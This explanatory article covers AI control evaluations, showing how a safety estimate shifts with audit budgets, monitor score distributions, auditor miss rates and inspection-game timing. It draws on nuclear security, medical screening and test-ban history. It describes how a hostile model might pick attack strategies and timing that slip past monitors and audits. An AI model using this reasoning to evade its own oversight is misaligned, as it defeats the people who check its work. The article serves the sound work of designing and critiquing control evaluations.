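# How AI Control Safety Estimates Depend on Game Parameters and Modelling Assumptions

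## What a control evaluation measures and what its number depends on

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that aims to keep an AI model from causing serious harm even if the model is trying to. Researchers build safeguards around the model, such as a second AI system that watches its work. They then run a control evaluation, which tests whether the safeguards would hold if the model deliberately tried to defeat them. The result is usually a probability. CeSIA's *Control Evaluations*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, gives an example target of less than a 0.1% chance that a model smuggles data out at any time during its deployment. OpenAI and Anthropic already use automated monitors as safeguards on AI agents, according to AISI's *How our new Control Red Team is stress-testing frontier monitors*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

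### Why evaluators assume a hostile model

In April 2025 nobody could reliably tell whether a model was hostile, as Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's plans. A model with goals of its own has a reason to behave well while people are testing it. Testers can stage an opportunity to misbehave and see whether the model takes it, but the situation has to look like real work, and some models may misbehave only on rare inputs that no tester thinks of.

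CeSIA contrasts control evaluations with capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and propensity evaluations, which measure what it tends to do. Suppose a model might hide a security flaw in a company's software. A capability evaluation tests whether the model can write such a flaw, and a propensity evaluation tests whether it does so of its own accord. A control evaluation assumes that the model will try to hide the flaw and tests whether the flaw reaches the finished product. A capability evaluation may be enough for a weak model, since a model that cannot do the damage needs no safeguards against doing it. Shah and colleagues introduce control when that argument no longer holds.

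The arithmetic behind this is short. Harm during a deployment comes from a hostile model or from something else, so

P(harm) ≤ P(hostile) × P(harm | hostile) + P(harm from other causes)

where the vertical bar means "given". The sign is ≤ because a hostile model's deployment may also contain an ordinary accident, and the sum then counts that deployment twice. A control evaluation estimates one factor only, P(harm | hostile). Measured safety, the evaluation's estimate of the probability that no unacceptable outcome occurs, is one minus that factor.

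Good safeguards make the bound on total risk less sensitive to the probability that the model is hostile, which nobody knows how to measure. Suppose, with invented figures, that P(harm | hostile) is 5% and the risk of harm from other causes is 2%. If the chance that the model is hostile is 20%, total risk is at most 0.2 × 5% + 2% = 3%. If the developer has no defensible figure for hostility and assumes 100%, the bound rises to 7%. With poor safeguards that put P(harm | hostile) at 90%, the same two assumptions about hostility give bounds of 20% and 92%.

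The last term of the inequality is easy to forget. Shah and colleagues classify AI risks by who, if anyone, intends harm, and a hostile model is only one of their cases. A human user may direct a model to do damage. A model running a power grid may burn out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. Harm may also arise from the interaction of many people and systems, with no single one at fault. A monitor built to catch sabotage might also catch some honest mistakes, but the success rate of staged sabotage cannot be used to estimate how many.

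### The exercise and its minimum

Two teams carry out a control evaluation. The blue team designs the safeguards, settles on them before the test, and runs them. The safeguards typically include a monitor, which is a trusted system that gives each piece of the model's work a suspicion score, and audits, which are costly checks of one piece of work, usually by a human. The red team plays the part of the hostile model. In the version that Shah and colleagues describe, it controls every AI model that the blue team does not trust and tries to bring about an outcome that both teams have agreed to count as a safety violation. CeSIA describes a small-scale version from research published in 2024, in which GPT-4 wrote solutions to programming problems, the weaker GPT-3.5 helped to check them, and GPT-4 also stood in for the human auditor.

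One successful attack does not bring the score to zero. Redwood Research's essay *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* states that its researchers' attacks sometimes got past every safeguard, and that they used the share of attempts that did so as their estimate of risk.

The red team tries several attack strategies. For each strategy a, s(a) is the probability that no unacceptable outcome occurs when the adversary uses it. Measured safety is the lowest s(a) among the strategies tried, because a hostile model is assumed to pick the strategy that works best. If three strategies have s(a) values of 99%, 97% and 92%, measured safety is 92%.

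This is a minimum over a list that people wrote. Adding a strategy to the list can lower the minimum and can never raise it, so the lowest value over all possible strategies is at or below the measured one. A fourth strategy that nobody thought of might leave safety at 70%, and the evaluation would still report 92%. For the reported figure to be a true lower bound on safety, the red team need not have found the worst attack there is. It must have found one at least as damaging as the attack that the real model would find. (Each s(a) is also an estimate from a limited number of runs, and the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to come out a little too low. That error is on the cautious side, and more runs shrink it. More runs of the same three attacks do nothing about the fourth.)

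CeSIA is fairly optimistic about how good the red team's search is likely to be. A red team has weeks or months to plan, while a deployed model may have only moments. The team also has full knowledge of the safeguards and can try again after failing, whereas a real model might be shut down after one failure. The chapter concludes that even human red teams probably do at least as well as a scheming model would, but it does not extend this claim to models whose abilities go beyond what people can follow. Shah and colleagues are more cautious about stress tests of this general kind. They think such tests are better at exposing weaknesses than at guaranteeing that none remain, because an unknown attack method may exist.

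In image recognition, for example, a major machine-learning conference in 2018 accepted papers on seven defences that relied on one family of techniques to resist manipulated images. Within months, Athalye and colleagues had designed better attacks that fully defeated six of the defences and partly defeated the seventh. The defences had not changed, but any score their inventors had computed was the lowest result against weaker attacks.

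### What evaluators observe and what they stipulate

Some of the inputs to measured safety are observed during the test itself. Evaluators can record the monitor's suspicion score for each piece of work, the auditor's conclusion about each audited piece, and whether the model completed its tasks, including the harmful one. But when an AI system stands in for the human auditor, as in the programming test, the audit outcomes depend on the assumption that people would have reached the same conclusions.

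Someone has to choose the remaining inputs, such as how many audits the company will pay for and how many months the safety claim should cover, because they can't be read from logs. The table lists six of these settings, with two plausible values for each. It uses an invented example in which an AI model writes 1,000 code changes a day for a software company.

| Setting | What it fixes | One plausible value | Another |
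|---|---|---|---|
| Audit budget | The number or share of pieces of work that auditors can check | 20 changes a day | 100 changes a day |
| Deployment length | The number of tasks or periods over which the company claims safety | One day (1,000 changes) | 90 days (90,000 changes) |
| Audit timing | When auditors spend the budget | 20 changes a day for 90 days | The first 1,800 changes and none after them (upfront auditing) |
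| Attack frequency | How often the adversary attempts harm during the deployment | Once in 90 days | In one change out of every 100 |
| Stopping rule | What follows a detected attack | The deployment ends | Auditors block that change and the model works on |
| Order of moves | Which side chooses its strategy after seeing the other's, and how much of it that side sees | The adversary knows the audit rule but not which changes auditors will draw | The company revises its audit rule after studying the adversary's pattern |

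The detection rate, the share of attacks that an audit catches under a given budget, combines the monitor's observed scores with a budget that the evaluators choose. Two teams with identical logs and different budgets will therefore report different detection rates, even if both calculate them correctly. The table leaves out the evaluators' earlier decisions about which models to trust and which outcomes to count as unacceptable. Redwood Research concedes that deciding whether to trust a model is messy.

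Evaluators conventionally assume the worst about the settings that describe the adversary. Redwood Research's evaluations assume that the model is constantly trying to subvert the safeguards, knows what they are, coordinates perfectly across all its running copies and attacks at whatever rate serves it best. They measure how well it carries out the attacks. The essay defends this division by arguing that the assumed traits are plausible and very hard to test, while skill at a given attack is closer to an ordinary capability. Allowing developers to argue from the model's supposed weaknesses would also give them many more ways to reach a flattering result, deliberately or by accident. Claude Shannon's maxim "the enemy knows the system" expresses a similar convention in cryptography.

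The same essay also describes the drawbacks of these assumptions. Its author doubts that most of the risk from misaligned AI lies in situations where all of them hold, and thinks that about half of control research should make them. Making them leads researchers to undervalue safeguards that would work well against a less capable adversary. In one project, the researchers needed a numerical optimisation on specialised chips to find the adversary's best rate of attack, a calculation that no model could plausibly do unaided. They still assumed that the adversary would attack at that rate, because they knew of no other assumption that was nearly as principled.

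No such convention exists for the settings that describe the developer. The most pessimistic settings would be an audit budget of zero and a deployment that never ends, and hardly any system would pass under them. The evaluator therefore has to enter realistic values for the budget, deployment length and stopping rule, and these are predictions about how a company will behave, often under commercial pressure. An evaluation can thus combine pessimistic assumptions about the model with optimistic ones about the company, and calling the whole evaluation "conservative" hides the optimistic ones.

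In nuclear security exercises, too, the outcome is observed but the threat is stipulated. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has staged mock attacks at commercial power plants since 1991. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* explains that they test a plant against the "design basis threat", an official description of the adversary that owners must be able to repel. A mock force with simulated weapons tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* limits its claim to the stipulated threat, saying that training and exercises should prepare a plant for an attack equivalent to it.

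By 1998, mock attackers had succeeded at 27 of the 57 plants tested, a failure rate of 47%. More recently, about five to ten percent of plants have failed each year. Both figures come from Lyman (2026), *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, a critical article from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. They are not directly comparable, because the NRC enlarged the assumed attacking force after September 2001 and, according to Lyman, later made concessions to the industry on other points. Neither figure covers attacks by aircraft or drone, and he writes that the NRC never required plants to defend against these.

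Who sets the test is also a choice. In April 2026 the commission gave plant owners a larger part in writing the attack scenarios, and after the current round of inspections it will observe a single exercise run by the plant itself (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). Lyman objects that self-run exercises leave too many chances to favour the defenders. His concern also applies to AI. If the company that built the safeguards also picks the attacks and the settings, a high score is weaker evidence. For tests against human misuse, Shah and colleagues recommend a red team separate from the people who built the defences, so that the two do not share blind spots.

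### Three senses of "checkable"

When a developer publishes a safety number, a reader may ask whether anyone can check it. The question has at least three meanings.

A control evaluation's number is *reproducible* if other people get it again from the same data and settings, *robust* if it stays roughly the same under other plausible settings, and *predictive* if it agrees with what happens in deployment. The first two terms follow the Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025), which reserves "reproducibility" for repeating the same analysis on the same data and "robustness" for trying justifiable alternative analyses on that data. Its third term, "replicability", means testing the same question on independent data. For a control evaluation, that would mean using a new red team with new attacks, which is valuable but still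 doesn't show what happens in deployment.

In practice, a finding can have one of these properties without the others. Three large studies of the social and behavioural sciences, all published in *Nature* in April 2026, give an idea of how much the rates differ. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* sampled 600 papers, only 24% of which had data available from their authors. Among the 143 datasets assessed, 53.6% of papers reproduced precisely and 73.5% at least approximately. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* had at least five analysts rework the data behind one claim from each of 100 studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result within a narrow tolerance, although 74% reached the same conclusion. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, by Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues,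 tested claims with new data and found replication rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on which of thirteen methods was used to define success.

None of these percentages transfers to AI safety, but the gap between 34% and 74% suggests that it is useful to check separately whether a change of settings alters a figure and whether it alters the decision based on that figure. A fall in measured safety from 99.9% to 99.5% may be harmless or disqualifying, depending on the threshold.

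A control evaluation can be reproduced if its developer publishes the scores, the audit outcomes and all the settings. Checking robustness takes more work, because somebody has to recompute the safety figure under other assumptions, but it requires no new facts about the world. Prediction is hard for a reason specific to control evaluations, which measure safety on the assumption that the model is hostile, when nobody knows whether it is. A year without incident could mean that the safeguards were excellent, or that they were useless and the model never attacked. Deployment can directly confirm or refute only the assumptions about the company: whether auditors reviewed 20 changes a day, and whether anyone shut the system down after the first detected attack.

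## An audit budget applied to a monitor's suspicion scores

The number of changes auditors can review determines how suspicious a change has to look before anyone reads it. In the running example, an AI model writes 1,000 code changes a day, so 20 audits a day are a budget of 2%. It makes sense for the company to audit the 20 changes with the highest suspicion scores. The number of attacks it catches then depends on how highly the attacks rank.

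### From a budget to a detection rate

Suppose the evaluators have 1,000 changes that they know to be honest and 200 in which the red team planted an attack. The monitor scores them all. The evaluators set a threshold just below the twentieth-highest score among the honest changes, so that 2% of honest changes exceed it. Then they count the attacks that score above the threshold. If 96 of the 200 do, the detection rate is 48%, provided that auditors recognise every attack they look at.

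The share of honest work above the threshold is the false positive rate, and the share of attacks above it is the true positive rate. Setting the false positive rate equal to the budget is a good approximation while attacks are rare. More exactly, if a share q of all work consists of attacks,

budget = (1 − q) × false positive rate + q × true positive rate

If one change in 90,000 is an attack, the second term is negligible. If one in 100 is an attack, the attacks use up four or five of the day's 20 audits, so the threshold has to rise to stay within the budget. In the example below, this lowers the detection rate for each attack from 48% to 44%.

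A lower threshold sends more honest work to the auditors and catches more attacks. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The curve's height at the audit budget on the horizontal axis is the detection rate. If the scores carry no information, the curve is a diagonal line, and auditing 2% of the work catches 2% of attacks, the same as selecting work at random.

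Only the order of the scores affects the curve. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) notes this for medical tests, and it means that a monitor scoring from 0 to 10 can be exactly as good as one scoring from 0 to 100. (Ties do matter. If 50 changes a day share the top score and auditors can read 20, an attack among them has a 40% chance of being read.)

An idealised monitor makes the relation easy to calculate. Its scores for honest work follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Its scores for attacks follow another of the same width, centred two standard deviations higher. If t is the threshold, measured in standard deviations above the honest average, then

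budget = 1 − Φ(t)

detection rate = Φ(2 − t)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A budget of 2% gives t = 2.05. That is just above the centre of the attack scores, so slightly under half of the attacks exceed it.

| Audit budget | Audits per 1,000 changes | Threshold t | Attacks above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3 | 2.75 | 23% |
| 1% | 10 | 2.33 | 37% |
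| 2% | 20 | 2.05 | 48% |
| 4% | 40 | 1.75 | 60% |
| 8% | 80 | 1.41 | 72% |
| 16% | 160 | 0.99 | 84% |
| 32% | 320 | 0.47 | 94% |
| 64% | 640 | −0.36 | 99% |

These figures come from a formula. With real scores, the top row would be unreliable, because only three honest changes out of 1,000 would determine the threshold.

### Why each doubling adds about the same amount

Each doubling of the audit budget from 1% to 16% adds 11 to 13 percentage points to the detection rate, so this part of the curve is nearly straight when plotted against the logarithm of the budget. *Adaptive Attacks on Trusted Monitors Subvert AI Control Protocols* (Terekhov, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in two coding settings, where measured safety rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the audit budget except near 0 and 1.

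In the idealised case, each of the early doublings of the audit budget catches a similar number of additional attacks. Each lowers the threshold by about 0.3 standard deviations, and over this range the threshold is moving through the middle of the attack scores, where they are most concentrated. At very small budgets, the threshold is in the upper tail of the attack scores, so a doubling catches few more attacks. At very large budgets, hardly any attacks are left to catch.

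The straight line is therefore inaccurate outside the middle range. The line through the values at 1% and 4% predicts that a budget of 0.125% catches 3% of attacks, but the formula gives 15%. It also predicts that a budget of 64% catches 105% of attacks, which is impossible.

Within the middle range, each 12-point gain in detection takes more audits than the last. Raising detection from 48% to 60% takes 20 more audits a day, and raising it from 72% to 84% takes 80 more. A company that delivers only half the audits it promises loses 12 points of detection, whether it delivers 20 a day instead of 40 or 80 instead of 160.

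Evaluators often summarise the entire curve by the area under it (AUC or AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen piece of honest work. The idealised monitor has an AUC of 92% but catches 48% of attacks within the audit budget. The AUC looks much better because most of the area lies at budgets that no company would fund.

Two monitors can have the same area under the ROC curve, 92%, and still catch very different shares of attacks at small budgets. For example, with the same honest scores as before, one monitor's attack scores might cluster tightly around a moderately suspicious value (average 1.58, standard deviation 0.5), while another's spread widely around a higher one (average 3.16, standard deviation 2). At a 1% budget, the first catches 7% of attacks and the second catches 66%. At a 20% budget, the first catches more, 93% compared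 with 88%.

*Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) raises this concern about rare events generally, because users care mostly about low false positive rates. Security researchers therefore often use a logarithmic scale for the horizontal axis. On a linear scale, all budgets up to 4% fall within the leftmost 4% of the plot.

### Auditors who miss attacks

The figures so far assume that auditors recognise every attack they read. If they recognise only a share r, the detection rate becomes r times the share of attacks that score above the threshold. With a 2% budget and auditors who miss 30% of the attacks they read, the detection rate falls from 48% to about a third. Even if these auditors read every change once, they would catch only 70% of attacks.

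A miss rate of 30% is realistic for skilled people doing a hard visual task. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers when about 1% of all the mammograms they read had cancer. When six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in one sitting, with cancer in half, they missed 12%.

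Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because the second reading took place in a laboratory and no patient's treatment depended on it. But the result fits many experiments on visual search, in which people become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as hard to reduce.

A control evaluation that measures r with attacks in half the audited changes may therefore well overstate the auditors' performance. In cancer screening and airport baggage checks, targets make up well under 1% of cases, as Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Attacks by an AI model could be rarer still. If a model attacks once in 90 days, auditors reading 20 changes a day would see at most one attack among 1,800 changes. The radiology experiment suggests a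 better test, in which evaluators plant known attacks in the ordinary queue at a low rate and count how many the auditors report.

Auditors of AI work can do much worse than radiologists. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), people given 90 minutes per research project caught 51% of the sabotaged projects at one cut-off and wrongly flagged 31% of the honest ones. Research projects are larger and less clearly defined than code changes, so these rates may not carry over. If they did, auditing 20 honest code changes a day would produce about six false alarms. A company with a rule to end the deployment after the first detected attack would then probably either shut the model down on the first day or start ignoring its auditors.

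Having two auditors read each change would catch almost exactly the same share of attacks as having one auditor read twice as many changes. If each auditor misses 30% of attacks, two independent readings would catch 91% of the attacks they covered. But 20 audits a day would then cover only 10 changes, which contain 37% of the attacks, so the auditors would catch 34% of all attacks. The assumption of independence is also generous, because a well-hidden fault tends to get past every auditor. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) measured what happens when an AI auditor reads the same program repeatedly and any one reading can block it. The gains shrank with each extra reading and levelled off before the auditor had caught every faulty program. Extra readings also give an honest program more chances to be blocked, so the false positive rate can only stay level or rise.

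### Scores that separate less well on new work

The two standard deviations of separation came from the evaluation's tasks. In deployment, the model may write longer programs or work in a language that the monitor handles badly. Suppose the honest changes now score half a standard deviation higher for suspicion, while the attacks' scores stay the same.

If the company keeps its old threshold, it still catches 48% of attacks, but 6% of honest work now exceeds the threshold and the auditors have 60 changes a day to review. If it raises the threshold to stay within 20 audits a day, detection falls to 29%. A fairly small shift in the scores therefore reduces detection about as much as cutting the budget from 20 audits a day to five. If an evaluation reported only the threshold, readers could not tell which of the two outcomes to expect.

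Shifts of this kind occur in AI monitors. Google DeepMind uses probes, which are detectors that take little compute, to spot users asking its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. Each probe computes a score from a model's internal activity, and the system can intervene if the score is above a threshold. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short inputs did not generalise to long ones, and they designed new versions to handle these. They also set their thresholds on one collection of data and measured errors on a different one, which gives a fairer idea of how well a threshold will work on new data.

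Their system also departs from the simple ranking rule by acting directly on very high or very low probe scores and consulting a slower, more expensive language model only about the cases in between. Consulting that model 8% of the time gave a lower error rate than either detector alone, although the error bars were wide. A company could use human audits this way too, if it were willing to block the most suspicious changes without reading them. The same number of audits would then produce a different detection rate.

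Hospitals have more experience with using the same scoring model at different sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed a commercial model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, through 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems. Each health system had first adjusted the model to its own past patients, and nobody was trying to fool it. Even so, the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale. At those thresholds, the model flagged between 4% and 17% of visits without sepsis, so one health system had to check about four times as large a share of these visits as another to get the same detection rate.

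Using a standard threshold would not have helped. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research which found that the first version of the same product caught 33% of sepsis cases at its standard alert thresholds, and that only 12% of its alerts were correct.

### A budget in hours

Companies pay auditors for their time, so an audit budget is more likely to be set in hours. Ten hours a day is enough for 20 audits at half an hour each. But the most suspicious changes may be longer or stranger than average. If they take an hour each, the same ten hours cover 10 changes, or 1% of the day's changes, and detection falls from 48% to 37%. At 90 minutes each, detection would be 32%.

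Auditors may do better with more time per audit. In the idealised example, halving the number of audits to double the time spent on each is worthwhile only if the auditors' hit rate improves by a factor of more than 1.29, for instance from 60% to above 77%. An evaluation would have to measure whether extra time helps that much.

Research on predicting software faults has long distinguished a budget set as a share of inspection effort from one set as a share of modules. *Revisiting Heterogeneous Defect Prediction* (2019) gives an example with 2,000 modules of code, 40 of them defective. With 20% of the total inspection effort, developers inspect 600 modules (30%) and find 10 of the 40 defective ones (25%). Reading the 20% as a share of modules would understate how many they inspected. The 20% figure is a convention in the field, and *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction*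 (2017) says there is "nothing magical" about it.

The number of defects found per hour of inspection also varies widely. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) collected older results on software inspections and found that they caught a median of 30% of defects, with a range from 8.5% to 92.7%. Inspectors found between 0.16 and 6 defects per staff-hour, so with a ten-hour budget they could have found anywhere from about two to sixty, even though these were ordinary mistakes that no one had tried to hide.

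Stating the budget in items avoids the problem of hours, but it requires defining an item. For an AI agent, an item could be a single command, a finished code change or a whole day's work. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice can affect measured performance. It evaluates the newer sepsis model in two ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays. The area under the curve was 0.86 when each stay was judged by its highest score, but 0.62 when each prediction was judged separately. The number of false alerts for every true one rose from 6 to 24.

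Part of the difference came from treating the two groups unevenly. For patients who developed sepsis, the first analysis used only the scores from the eight hours before it began, so earlier false alerts were left out. Patients without sepsis also tended to have much shorter stays, which gave fewer chances for a false alert. A control evaluation could have the same problem if its staged attacks came from long sessions and its honest work from short ones, or the reverse.

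### What "90% safe" leaves out

Suppose a developer reports that a deployment is 90% safe against one attack, meaning that auditors would catch the attack nine times out of ten. With the idealised monitor, the company reaches that figure by auditing 24% of all changes, or 236 a day. It needs only 43 audits a day if the monitor has three standard deviations of separation, and only three a day if the monitor has four standard deviations. Even with a monitor that scores at random, the company can reach 90% safety if auditors read 90% of the changes.

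So the bare figure carries almost no information about the monitor. Nor does it tell a customer what will happen if the company cannot afford the assumed number of audits. If the first of these companies cuts back from 236 audits a day to 20, its 90% becomes 48% without any change in the model or the monitor. (The figure may also depend on how often an unnoticed attack would work. If only half of the missed attacks did any harm, a detection rate of 80% would be enough for 90% safety.)

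Publishing the whole ROC curve answers much of this objection. Readers can apply the audit budget they think is realistic, so nobody has to defend 2% or 20% as the right one. The curve also separates the ranking of the scores, which the evaluators observed, from the point on the curve that the company chose when it set its budget.

But a curve drawn from a single attack strategy can mislead at any budget other than the one the red team assumed. For example, the attack scores of the two monitors with an area of 92% could instead belong to two strategies against one monitor. At a 20% budget, auditors catch the strategy with tightly clustered scores 93% of the time and the one with widely spread scores 88% of the time, so the red team would report the spread strategy as the worst case. That strategy's curve shows auditors catching 66% of attacks at a 1% budget. But an adversary who knew the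 budget was 1% would use the clustered strategy, which auditors would catch 7% of the time.

The strategy that determines measured safety can thus change with the budget. The red team has to search again at each budget, or at least the evaluators have to plot safety for every strategy it found and take the lowest value at each budget. Either option is more work than drawing one line through existing scores.

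The auditors' hit rate can't be derived from the suspicion scores either, so it needs another source. A developer could publish it beside the curve, along with the hours spent on each audit, and mark the budget it intends to pay for. Outsiders with access to the audit records could then compare that budget with the audits the company ran. They would also need the dates, because a company that budgets 1,800 audits for 90 days doesn't have to run 20 every day.

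## The arms-control inspection game: periods, inspections and violations

In the early 1960s, arms-control experts studied how to spread a fixed number of audits over time against an opponent who may be counting them. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. The Americans could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake by seismograph, so they wanted to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors, but the Soviets would accept only a few visits a year. If inspectors used all their visits by June, they could not visit any more sites that year.

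*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), a RAND Corporation memorandum, turned this into a mathematical game. An inspector may examine a fixed number of items from a series of known length, such as a year's seismic events or the output of an assembly line. The inspected side, or inspectee, can count the inspections and chooses when to break the rules. Dresher solved the game for an inspectee who violates at most once and for one who violates as often as possible. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) extended the game to any number of intended violations. In the running example, a period is one code change, an inspection is an audit and a violation is an attack.

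### One period at a time

The state of the game consists of the number of periods remaining (n), the number of inspections the inspector has left (m), and the maximum number of violations the inspectee still intends (k). In each period, the inspector chooses whether to inspect and the inspectee simultaneously chooses whether to violate. An inspection during a violation always catches it and ends the game. An uninspected violation earns the inspectee a reward, which is r_k for the next violation, r_(k−1) for the one after, and so on. If the inspector catches a violation, the inspectee loses b times the reward it would have earned, where b is the penalty factor.

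Whatever one side gains, the other loses. The value v(n,m,k) is the inspector's expected payoff when both sides play as well as they can, and it is zero or negative. The table gives the inspector's payoff for each pair of choices.

| | Inspectee obeys | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | v(n−1, m−1, k) | b × r_k, and the game ends |
| Inspector does not inspect | v(n−1, m, k) | v(n−1, m, k−1) − r_k |

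Three of the four cells contain the value of a shorter game, so the game can be solved backwards from two simple cases. If the inspector has an inspection for every remaining period, the inspectee obeys and the value is 0. If the inspector has none, the inspectee violates freely and collects every reward still available.

Suppose the game has three periods, one inspection and one intended violation, with a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1. If the inspector inspects in the first period and the inspectee violates, the inspector gets +1. If the inspectee violates without an inspection, the inspector gets −1. If the inspector inspects and finds nothing, the inspectee can violate safely later, so the inspector also gets −1. If neither side acts, two periods and one inspection remain, and that shorter game is worth −1/3 to the inspector.

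An inspector who inspects with probability ¼ has the same expected payoff whether the inspectee obeys or violates: ¼ × (−1) + ¾ × (−1/3) = −½ if it obeys, and ¼ × 1 + ¾ × (−1) = −½ if it violates. With any other probability, the inspectee could hold the inspector's expected payoff below −½. The value of the game is therefore −0.50.

Von Stengel's formula gives the answer for any n, m and k without working backwards:

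v(n,m,k) = −t(n,m,k) / s(n,m)

s(n,m) = the sum, for i from 0 to m, of C(n,i) × b^(m−i)

t(n,m,k) = the sum, for i from 1 to k, of r_(k+1−i) × C(n−i, m)

C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n. Broadly, t is the total the inspectee can hope to gain, and s scales that total down to account for the inspections and the penalty. In the example, s = 1 + 3 = 4 and t = C(2,1) = 2, which again gives −0.50. The best probability of inspecting in the current period is s(n−1, m−1) / s(n,m), which is 1/4 here.

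### Changing one number at a time

With every reward set to 1, the formula gives these values for some small games.

| Periods n | Inspections m | Violations k | Penalty b | t / s | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/4 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/5 | −0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3/11 | −0.27 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3/4 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | −0.67 |

Adding one period raises the inspector's loss by 0.10. Adding a second inspection more than offsets this and cuts the loss to less than half. Letting the inspectee plan a second violation raises the loss by 0.25, and removing the penalty raises it by 0.17. The players' skill at inspecting and evading is the same in every row.

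At least when b is 1, an evaluator cannot read the probability of a successful attack from the game's value. In the three-period game, an inspectee who violates at once succeeds 75% of the time and incurs the penalty the other 25%, for an average of 0.50. One who waits until the inspection is over, and obeys if it has not happened before the last period, succeeds 50% of the time and never incurs the penalty. That also averages 0.50, so the two plans are equally good for the inspectee despite their different success rates.

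The penalty also affects the schedule. Von Stengel shows that an inspector with a single inspection should give every period the same chance of being inspected except the last, whose chance should be 1 + b times as large. With b = 1 and three periods, the chances are 25%, 25% and 50%. If the inspector wrongly assumes that the inspectee cares about the penalty and adopts this schedule, the inspectee violates at once and succeeds 75% of the time, compared with 67% if the chances were equal.

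Whether detection deters violators was already debated when Dresher wrote. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection may not deter a violator unless it fears consequences that outweigh the gains, and examined possible consequences, from world opinion to military countermeasures. The deterrent effect is even less clear for an AI model. Shutdown deprives the model of later attacks, but the game already counts that loss because it ends when the inspector catches a violation. The penalty covers only the model's other reasons to avoid being caught, which evaluators can't observe. Since a control evaluation assumes that the model will attack anyway, b = 0 seems the natural setting. It also makes the results easy to read, because with one intended violation the size of the loss is then the probability that the violation succeeds.

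### A number of inspections or a percentage

American officials argued over whether to ask for a fixed number of inspections or for inspections of a share of suspicious events. A paper by George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's science adviser, set out both options in January 1960. It is attached to a White House memorandum, *Memorandum for the Record by Keeny*. The United States estimated that its proposed detection system would locate about 105 Soviet earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75. The system would fail to identify between 25 and 70 of these as natural, depending on how many monitoring stations other countries accepted. Kistiakowsky's options included inspecting 20% of the unidentified events or a flat ten events a year.

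According to the paper, an inspection quota set as a percentage of unidentified events was technically safer than a fixed number, because it would adjust if estimates were wrong or a year had more earthquakes. It would also reward the Soviets for improving the detection system, since fewer unidentified events would mean fewer inspections. A fixed number was easier to negotiate and to explain to the public, and the paper predicted that it would deter violations about equally well.

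In Dresher's game, a quota set as a fixed number of inspections is interchangeable with one set as a percentage of events only while everyone agrees on n. With b = 0, the inspector's best schedule makes every possible set of m periods equally likely, so a single violation succeeds with probability 1 − m/n. Ten inspections therefore leave a secret test a 60% chance of escaping detection among 25 unidentified events, and an 86% chance among 70. Inspecting 20% of the events leaves an 80% chance in both cases.

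Later that month the Americans drafted an instruction to their negotiators that called the choice between the two forms "of secondary importance", provided that the level of inspection matched the scientific facts (*Tabs A and B to Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1960). The choice mattered more to the Soviets. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, the American draft treaty of 1961 allowed 12 to 20 inspections a year, depending on the number of unidentified events, while the Soviet Union would accept only three, however many events there were. The Americans eventually came down to seven, but the two sides never agreed on a quota, and the treaty they signed in 1963 left underground testing legal.

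How much the gap between three and seven inspections mattered depends on k, the number of secret tests. *Memorandum for the File* (1963), in Foreign Relations of the United States, records that by February 1963 the American negotiator William Foster expected 40 or 50 unidentified events a year. With 45 events and random selection, three inspections would catch a single secret test only 7% of the time, and seven would catch it only 16% of the time. But if the Soviets needed ten tests in a year, three inspections would catch at least one of them 54% of the time, and seven would catch at least one 85% of the time. Keeny had made the same point in 1960, when the Defense Department wanted to inspect every unidentified event above magnitude 5. He replied that deterrence did not need complete coverage, because only a series of tests would be a real security threat.

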